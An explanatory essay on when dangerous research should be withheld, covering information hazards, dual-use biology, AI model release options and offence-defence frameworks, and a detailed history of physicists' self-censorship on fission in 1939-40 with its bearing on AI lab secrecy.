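# Withholding dangerous knowledge from publication: the historical precedents and how far they apply to AI

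## What does it mean to withhold dangerous knowledge?

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI models, announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

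Withholding dangerous knowledge means keeping all or part of a true finding from the public for fear that someone would use it to do harm. Physicists tried withholding research on nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War, and governments later used the law to keep nuclear weapon designs secret. Biologists have argued since the early 2000s about whether to withhold findings, mostly from experiments on viruses. Since 2019 AI developers have faced the same question about their models, and now also about findings the models produce. Withholding is the exception in most of science, because scientists publish so that others can check their results and build on them.

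### Information hazards and dual-use research

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. False information can also kill, as when people believe a poisonous drug is safe, but Bostrom leaves it aside because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious. Calling a fact an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should hide it. The genome of a deadly virus is an information hazard even if every vaccine maker needs it, and Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

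Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for good or harm. According to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, a 2017 review by the US National Academies, the phrase first referred to work with both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics as the classic case. The idea spread to biology after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. But almost all life-science research could be used for good or harm, so the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government set up in 2005, defined a narrower class called "dual use research of concern". This is work that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment.

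People still have to judge case by case. No international standard exists for weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). Many journal editors check manuscripts for such risks, but voluntarily and inconsistently. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its policy on dual-use research of concern with one that bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Under the new policy, an information hazard is one of the harmful consequences that can put an experiment in this category. The policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review when they receive a worrying manuscript.

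### What people can hold back

The smallest disclosure is that something is possible. In Bostrom's example, demonstrating a nuclear bomb shows other governments that the effort to build one can succeed, which makes it more likely that one of them will repeat it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this much, since any cryptographer who read their announcement learned that there was something to find. A general idea reveals somewhat more. Bostrom suggests that the idea of making a bomb by splitting atoms may be enough for a well-prepared team to work out the rest.

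A detailed method describes the steps in enough depth for someone else to repeat them. Biologists fought over publishing such methods when two papers described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily. A laboratory that obtains materials or data, such as a pathogen sample or its genetic sequence, can use them without having devised anything. People can use a working tool without even understanding how it works. OpenAI withheld such a tool in February 2019, when it showed the public what its text generator GPT-2 could do but did not release the full model.

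How much protection withholding knowledge gives depends on who wants to use it. A national laboratory with hundreds of specialists may only need to know that something can be done, while an amateur may fail without the finished tool. Keeping a method secret therefore probably hinders amateurs more than states.

Hiding an idea also carries a risk, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. A badly kept secret may therefore be worse than a paper that nobody reads. Bostrom counts even discussion of published facts as an "attention hazard" if it points people towards the most potent ones, because someone who wants to do harm has many options and does not know which are best.

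### Ways of holding back, and who decides

NSABB's 2007 guidelines, *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, treat publication as a choice about what to say, when to say it and who can read it, as well as whether to publish at all. In practice, people withhold knowledge in about six ways, which differ most in who makes the final decision.

The simplest form of withholding is silence, in which a researcher discovers something and tells no one. The researcher or team decides alone, and nobody else can review the decision because nobody else knows about it. The decision also doesn't bind anyone else, so another laboratory can make the same discovery and publish it.

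When publication is delayed, the public still gets everything in the end. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* approved a paper that modelled a terrorist attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. A senior official at the US health department then wrote to the journal. The journal, which had the final say, postponed the paper, met government representatives to hear their concerns, and published it that July. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings AI companies together with outside researchers, distinguishes delays by what ends them. Authors may wait until safeguards are ready, fix a date in advance, or hold off until some outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. Scientists who wait may lose credit for a discovery, and one remedy that Partnership on AI suggests is to publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string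 of characters computed from the text. The hash does not reveal what the paper contains, but it lets the authors prove later that they had written it.

Partial publication leaves out the dangerous portion and prints the rest. Authors and editors decide what to leave out, sometimes on official advice. NSABB advised against publishing the H5N1 experiments in detail, but the National Academies point out that it has no legal authority to restrict anything. Donald Kennedy, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote in 2005 that officials can advise and editors should listen, but officials cannot order a journal to drop a paper merely because they consider it sensitive.

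Restricted access means that whoever holds a model or result lets chosen people use or read it without releasing it to the public. For example, after the US government warned about encryption in December 2026, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" and added that the company could not yet give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Restricted access keeps some of the benefits of publication, since recipients can check the work or prepare a defence. But vetting people takes a lot of work, and it gives whoever does it some power over other people's research.

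Legal classification makes secrecy legally binding, and only authorized government officials can impose or lift it. In the United States, a Reagan-era directive, NSDD-189, makes open release the rule for research that the government has not classified, unless a statute restricts it. The First Amendment's protection of speech also strongly limits officials' power to suppress research that the government did not fund. The notable exception is information about nuclear weapons, which is "born secret", meaning that it counts as classified from the moment it exists unless officials later decide otherwise.

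A firm keeps trade secrets because they make money, whether or not they are dangerous, and it ordinarily owes the public no explanation. Bostrom lists some of the methods firms use: non-disclosure agreements, physical security, doing work in-house instead of hiring contractors, and pay designed to keep employees from leaving for a rival.

### What an AI developer can release

AI developers have more to choose between than the author of a scientific paper, because a model comes in parts. To make one, a developer runs a program that works through a huge collection of examples and adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model produces good outputs. These numbers are the weights. They are what makes the model work, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run it. The developer can then release any of the following, separately or together:

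- A paper, which describes what the developer did and found in as much or as little detail as its authors like.
- Code, meaning the software that trains the model or runs it. Partnership on AI considers code that trains a model on a single chip much less open to misuse than code that easily spreads the job across hundreds.
- Training data, the text, pictures or other examples from which the model learned. Anyone who wants to repeat the training needs this data or something like it.
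- The weights themselves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.
- Paid use through the company's servers. The customer sends a request over the internet, the company's computers run the model, and the customer receives only the answer. Software usually connects to the model through an application programming interface, or API.

Somebody who downloads the weights of a large model still needs the computing infrastructure to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access for this reason. An open-weight release is therefore more useful to a company or a government with its own data centre than to a student with a laptop.

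Once the weights are out, though, the developer cannot take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes this as having "no undo button". A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off an abusive customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and points out that the developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. Weights are a file, so people can copy them as often as they like and run the model without any contact with the company that made it. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on fresh examples, and in doing so can remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on.

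Developers can do a little about misuse after releasing a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in the weights, and methods for inferring which original model a modified copy descends from. These can help investigators trace misuse, and they make anonymous misuse harder. But they don't prevent anyone from using a copy, and a determined person can defeat them.

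Withdrawing server access is not a perfect remedy either. A company can stop further use by closing an account, but the customer keeps the answers already received and anything learned from them. The customer may also have used those answers for distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a "student" model learning by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher".

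This difference gives cautious developers an argument for waiting. The legal scholar Crootof (2019) observed in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that researchers can always release something later but can never rein it in afterwards. Crootof also recognized that, followed strictly, this argument would rule out releasing anything, because nobody can predict every misuse. Open weights also have benefits. They let outsiders audit a model, let hospitals or small firms run one privately on their own machines, and make everyone less dependent on a handful of providers. And a developer that withholds its weights may only be postponing the spread of a capability, because open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by a matter of months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

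### Preventing harm and keeping an advantage

People withhold knowledge mainly to prevent harm or to keep an advantage over a rival. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers both reasons because it does not specify whose harm counts. A firm suffers from an information hazard when it loses business because a competitor has learned its process. So does a criminal, from his own point of view, when the police learn where he is. In military matters the two reasons are hard to separate, because a state that keeps a weapon design from its enemy is both preventing harm and keeping an advantage.

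The difference matters much more among private companies, and it is hard to see from outside. A developer may exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the danger is real because the developer has withheld the evidence that would settle the question. In the December case, keeping the methods secret makes it harder for attackers to repeat the work, but it also keeps rival laboratories from learning how the work was done, whatever the companies intended. OpenAI and Anthropic went to the government, which is some evidence of a protective motive, since a firm that wanted only an advantage would have had less reason to tell anyone. But this does not show how much of the remaining secrecy the danger requires.

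Governments are also suspected of keeping secrets out of self-interest. Bostrom, who takes the case for secrecy seriously, warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on how access to classified information gives insiders status and power. Openness can be self-interested too. Scientists need publications to advance their careers, and a company that gives its software away may hope that others will build on it.

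As a partial remedy, Crootof proposes that developers who withhold a system disclose what it can do and why they are withholding it. Others can then weigh the stated danger against the commercial benefit of secrecy, and criticise reasons that seem weak. This can work for a text generator, because the developer can publish samples of its output. It works less well for a discovery like the one in December, where a description precise enough to convince a sceptic might also help an attacker.

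## How can a past case be compared with AI?

People can find a precedent for almost any view about withholding. Those who want OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their December findings can cite software security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they discover, while those who want the findings kept secret can cite the atomic bomb. To choose between these comparisons, we need to know why publication protects people in one field and endangers them in another.

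According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed in 2004 that cases be compared by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He wanted to reconcile two conflicting slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from Americans in the Second World War. An army gains little from publishing its weaknesses, because it knows who its own people are and can order them to fix things. Disclosure helps defenders more when many strangers rely on a system and nobody can reach them all privately. Secrecy also stops working sooner when attackers can easily repeat their attacks. An army storming a base may get only one chance to learn where the defences are, but a hacker can probe a firewall again and again.

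*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) asks when a government should publish information that terrorists could use. It models a government and a terrorist group that both search for weak points, and finds that release often helps if the government can draw on the wider society better than the terrorists can use what they read. One example is the fingerprint system at US borders. Two outside researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade the system by degrading their own prints, and that checking more fingers whenever the prints were poor would make this harder. The programme's managers had never thought of this trick, so they could hardly have known to consult the right experts in private.

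### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, extended this work to scientific research, and to AI in particular. They ask whether publishing a result will increase or reduce deliberate misuse overall, and call the answer the offence-defence balance of knowledge. They leave out accidents and the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a result can do badly on their test and still be worth publishing.

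The first factor is counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would obtain the knowledge even if it were not published. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from one another, and if most of them would have it anyway, publication helps them little. The same goes for defenders. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse that everyone already knows about, but it is much more useful if it identifies one of a system's many hidden weaknesses.

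People also have to be able to understand and apply what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. Knowledge meant for defence may also help attackers, since the design of a detector shows them what to avoid. Knowledge useful for attack often doesn't help defenders, as with a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

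The rest of the framework is about defence. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people publication might bring in to look for a fix, and whether an effective fix exists. That depends on whether the flaw is superficial or part of the basic design, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Even a good fix does little if spreading it is too expensive. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but some fixes have to be made separately in each place. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which owners would have had to do one building at a time.

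Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. The zone depends on what is published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, even very strong teams gain from reading it. Finished attack code extends the zone to people with almost no skill. An AI project can have several zones. Its central insight helps strong laboratories that had missed it, its code helps weaker programmers, and its weights help anyone who could not have paid for the training.

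### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Suppose harm equals the number of attackers who hold the knowledge multiplied by the share of targets still exposed. If a researcher publishes a software bug, 50 of 1,000 would-be attackers can use it, but 40 of those 50 would have found it anyway. If the researcher stays silent, nobody fixes the bug and every target remains exposed, so the harm is 40 × 1 = 40.

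| What the researcher has | Attackers if published | Targets exposed after publication | Harm if published | Harm if silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug with a good patch | 50 | 10% | 5 | 40 |
| A bug that almost nobody can fix | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 40 |
| An easy tool, with a good patch against it | 600 | 10% | 60 | 30 |

Publishing the fixable bug enables ten more attackers but protects most of the targets, so it is clearly the better choice. With the unfixable bug, the ten extra attackers make withholding the better choice. The last row is the most relevant to AI. The patch works as well as before, but the tool is so easy to use that 600 people can attack with it, only 30 of whom would otherwise have had an equivalent, so publishing doubles the harm.

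In general, publishing does less harm than silence when the share of targets still exposed is smaller than the ratio of attackers under silence to attackers under publication. For the bug, this threshold is 40/50, or 80%, so a patch that protects more than 20% of targets is enough. For the tool, it is 30/600, or 5%, so the patch has to protect more than 95% of targets, which few fixes do.

The answer also depends on how many attackers would have found the fixable bug on their own. If only 4 of the 50 would have, silence gives a harm of 4 and publication gives 5. So two people can agree about the patch and still disagree about publishing, because they have different guesses about what attackers already know.

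A third option is to tell only those who can fix the problem. If a private warning protects as many targets as publication would, the harm falls to 4 for the bug and 3 for the tool, lower than with either publication or silence. But somebody has to be able to reach most of the targets without alerting the public, and attackers may work out the flaw by studying the patch. The calculation counts all attackers equally, although one intelligence agency could do more damage than 500 amateurs, and it leaves out the added danger between publication and repair.

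*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI laboratory chooses when attackers and defenders each get its newest system. An attacker needs only a working exploit, whereas a defender must find the flaw, build a patch, test it and wait for people to install it. Giving both sides the system on the same day leaves defenders at this disadvantage, and giving it to defenders first offsets some of it. A panel of language models, standing in for experts, estimated what each side can do, so I would trust the mechanism more than any particular length of head start.

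According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), giving chosen defenders early access helps only if they have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release.

### What AI borrowed from software security

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had taken too many of their ideas from software security. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Several of its critics used the field's arguments for openness, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. These are good arguments when somebody can write a patch in a few weeks and send it over the internet.

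Many misuses of AI exploit human habits, which are harder to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to give up. Warning the public can also do harm, because people who learn to distrust fake messages may start to distrust real ones.

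Detection is at best a partial defence. After a detector filtered the output of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A detector that works in the laboratory may also be impractical elsewhere. To catch cloned voices, a telephone company might have to monitor ordinary calls and would flag some innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

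Their examples were mostly of fake text and fake voices, so the conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to every AI system of 2026. When a model finds flaws in software, the defence is an ordinary patch, so the comparison with software security is much closer. But software security is changing too. Landolt and colleagues point out that AI agents now let many people find the same flaw cheaply, and that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. A rule that worked for software in 2015 may be a poor guide even for software now. The outlook is worse in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers there currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

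The amount of research one judges at a time also matters. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing a whole strand of work, including the methods likely to grow out of it, because a single paper often looks harmless. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but other researchers soon built models that were easier to steer. The same advice applies to comparisons with historical cases. Any single AI paper will look trivial beside the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

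### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers who want to publish often argue that another group will soon release the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe leave this argument out of their framework, although they do consider the possibility that attackers will discover the result on their own. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Their reason becomes clear when ten laboratories could each release the tool in the worked example. Each expects another to release it, so all ten do, and each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Together, the ten releases raise the harm from 30 to 60. A laboratory that asks what the whole field should do has to count that increase.

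But a rule for the whole field helps only if the field follows it. If nine laboratories hold back a result and the tenth publishes it next month, the nine have delayed it by a month. That delay may help a lot, but only if defenders use the time. Shevlane and Dafoe's instruction to exclude the argument that someone else will publish is therefore better suited to choosing a norm than to deciding what to do when a rival is known to be about to publish. I think excluding the argument in that situation goes too far. Usually, though, the claim that someone else will publish is a guess, and people who want credit for the result have a motive to make it.

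Commey counts releases by competitors, together with theft, distillation and independent development, among the ways people can get a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. The effect of withholding depends on who gets a substitute first. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get one, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. The chance of still having no substitute after a time *t* is e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by the average wait. After one year, about 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be without one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, an immediate release would therefore add more capability to the defenders.

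This doesn't settle the matter in favour of release. Casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly the full benefit from it, and the developer cannot recall the weights if the release proves harmful. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Nobody has yet measured how long real attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that on cybersecurity tasks the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But a gap between release dates only roughly indicates when a particular hospital or criminal group can use a model.

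Developers of open-weight models make a related argument about "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They argue that this risk is small if the model only repeats what is easily available elsewhere. The reasoning is sensible, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations do not systematically compare models with those existing tools, so developers often assert that the marginal risk is small without measuring it.

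Small increases in risk can also add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each release is 5% more dangerous than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after fifteen of them the danger has doubled. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk in advance and comparing every release with that. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field, this stops developers from judging each release only against the last one.

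### What reviews of historical analogies found

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. The study covers governance in general, but much of it is relevant to secrecy. Vermeer found that governments have controlled physical things, such as uranium, far more successfully than knowledge or software. American export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption methods, and Vermeer warns against policies that depend heavily on controlling who has software or model weights.

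Vermeer argues that AI resembles nuclear technology, genetic engineering and the internet but fully matches none of them, and that the best precedent depends on how AI turns out. If dangerous AI needs enormous resources and equipment that governments can monitor, they can draw lessons from nuclear governance. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, the better model may be genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on their own restrictions in the 1970s. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to the private sector, as they did with the internet.

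The comparison depends partly on how one describes the cases. Vermeer classifies genetic engineering as not dual-use because the study describes biotechnology policy as it stood in the 1970s and deliberately sets biological weapons aside. That is reasonable for studying voluntary pauses in research, but it leaves out the dual-use research that has worried biologists so much, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about withholding dangerous results in biology.

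*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different, because AI is general-purpose, consists largely of software and is developed mainly by private companies, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison don't require a close likeness. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings about what failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.

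That is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but the analogy is less help in judging whether secrecy is effective, because the works Hatz reviewed disagree. One found that physicists' early efforts at secrecy had limited or ambiguous success, another stressed that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and a third argued that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. Hatz also included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. People who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such a work, so the review cannot show how useful the comparison is overall.

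### What a few cases cannot show

A historical case can show that something is possible, and often how it happened. The master-key episode shows that a researcher can publish a real weakness that nobody can cheaply repair, and why the repair was so expensive. It cannot show how often AI research will reveal such weaknesses. For that we would need to count all the relevant publications, including the unremarkable ones. Commey makes the same point about AI, noting that five well-documented model releases cannot establish how common any pattern is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses case comparisons in this limited way. It draws lessons about transparency from oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented important data, without suggesting that AI companies share their motives.

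The cases people discuss are also not a representative sample. Vermeer chose four technologies partly because they differ from one another, but mainly because influential people were already invoking them. Dramatic cases, such as the atomic bomb, tend to become famous. An editor quietly persuading an author to cut a paragraph usually goes unnoticed, even if the cut did more good than a famous act of secrecy.

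Leaks distort the record further. If 20 of 100 secrets leak and governments later declassify 5 of the other 80, a historian who collects every known case will find 25 secrets and conclude that 80% leaked, when the true figure is 20%. Shapiro and Siegel describe a similar problem in research on terrorism. Analysts can count the attacks that succeeded, but governments keep secret many of the attacks they prevented, so outsiders can't tell whether a quiet year was due to good policing or to a lack of attempts.

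This bias makes secrets look less durable than they are. Some of the harms of secrecy are hidden too, so the bias doesn't show that secrecy is more beneficial than it looks. If a secret kept someone from inventing a defence, that person probably never found out. A better study would start from a list of attempts to withhold something and follow each one to its outcome. Scientific journals that screen manuscripts for security risks could build such a list from their own files, but a list for AI would require companies to disclose how often they hold something back.

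## Did physicists' silence about fission in 1939 and 1940 work?

Physicists tried twice to keep research on nuclear fission out of the journals before any government required it. The first attempt, in the spring of 1939, failed within weeks. The second began a year later in the United States and kept several important results unpublished until after the war. A well-known argument for locking down AI laboratories rests on one of those results, a measurement of carbon whose secrecy supposedly kept Germany from building a nuclear reactor.

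In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, and splits it. Each split releases energy, but a reactor or a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split cause more splits. When news of fission spread in January 1939, nobody knew whether it released neutrons, or how many.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind, since nobody had yet discovered fission. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace that people at the time had some reason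 to see Szilard as a crank (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

### The first attempt

*Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Weart, reconstructs what happened next from the physicists' letters and from interviews. When Szilard heard about fission in New York, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, which he considered remote, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work.

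On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he might send a cable in a few weeks if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

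The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi hated the idea, but Szilard remembered him saying that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. Fermi asked the journal to delay printing. Then the group heard about the French paper, and Fermi concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

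On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, signed a telegram to Paris proposing that authors keep sending papers to journals, that the journals delay printing them, and that laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. A group in Washington that had been doing similar work agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, went along with it, though he doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

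The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because they had read in an American news release that the Washington group had already announced the neutrons. The release was wrong, as the Washington physicists had seen a few delayed neutrons, a side effect that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable and asked again, but Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now". The Columbia physicists then gave up and released their own papers.

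The misunderstanding was only one of the French team's reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The team also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. If others published first, the French could lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if everyone cooperated.

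On 22 April, *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Both governments then supported research, and the paper may have helped start Soviet work too.

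It is harder to say how long a successful pact would have delayed this. Szilard had thought about chain reactions almost alone for six years, but fission made the idea much more obvious. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat also noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and told nobody until the war began. So the pact would have depended on people Szilard did not know he had to ask.

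Publication also helped the side Szilard wanted to win. The French paper alarmed Thomson as well as Harteck, and in 1941 British scientists persuaded the Americans that a bomb was practical. Wellerstein considers this, rather than Szilard and Albert Einstein's famous letter to President Roosevelt, the real turning point of the American programme. The French paper was only one of several origins of British interest, but a pact that kept German officials uninformed for another year might also have delayed the British.

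### The second attempt

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, who could not build a reputation on withheld papers. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

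Szilard had already begun withholding work from publication. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long set of calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the editors not to print it until further notice. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, because slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium. Carbon, as graphite, was much easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water, and the measurement suggested that it would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the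 Columbia papers go ahead in 1939, now asked him to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Turner argued that in a reactor uranium-238 would absorb neutrons and turn into a new element that could sustain one. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, hinting at an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

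On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first element on that route. They had not connected their work with the fission problem, so it did not occur to them to withhold it. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then found a way to organise the secrecy. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and proposed a committee to control what American journals published. He became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, wrote to the editors. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the US government released in August 1945, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to the members and then told the editors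 what the members had decided. The arrangement was voluntary, and the history praises American scientists for their complete cooperation. After the German army overran France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

Breit also had to protect the authors' claim to their discoveries. A journal records the date it receives a manuscript, so an author who submitted a paper and agreed to a delay could later prove priority. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley used the same system after it discovered plutonium. According to a book review in Inference, the group sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed unpublished until after the war. Partnership on AI now suggests cryptographic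 hashes, which can also prove priority but don't require an editor to hold the paper.

The American scheme succeeded in stopping publication, but its effect on other countries is less clear. Ord reports that German physicists worked out the plutonium idea in July 1940, about two months after Turner, and that the British did so early in 1941. Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, from spies. They then found McMillan and Abelson's letter, which the *Physical Review* had published three years earlier. So Turner's silence probably gained little time against Germany, and the letter did less damage than the protesters feared.

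### The graphite story

The most famous claim that the physicists' secrecy worked concerns Fermi's unpublished measurement of neutron absorption in graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured the absorption in German graphite and found it too high for a reactor. The German programme turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published, German physicists might have noticed the discrepancy between the two results, and the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

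In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the claim much more strongly. He writes that without Fermi's figure the Germans could not correct Bothe's error, and that the resulting wrong turn "ultimately doomed" their weapons effort. He also dates Fermi's measurement to the autumn of 1940, although Fermi made it in the spring. Aschenbrenner concludes that American AI companies should guard their methods and weights like military secrets, with isolated data centres, vetted staff and government help. But most of these measures are meant to stop spies, whereas Szilard stopped Fermi from publishing. Even if the graphite story is true, it is better evidence for not publishing than for any particular kind of security.

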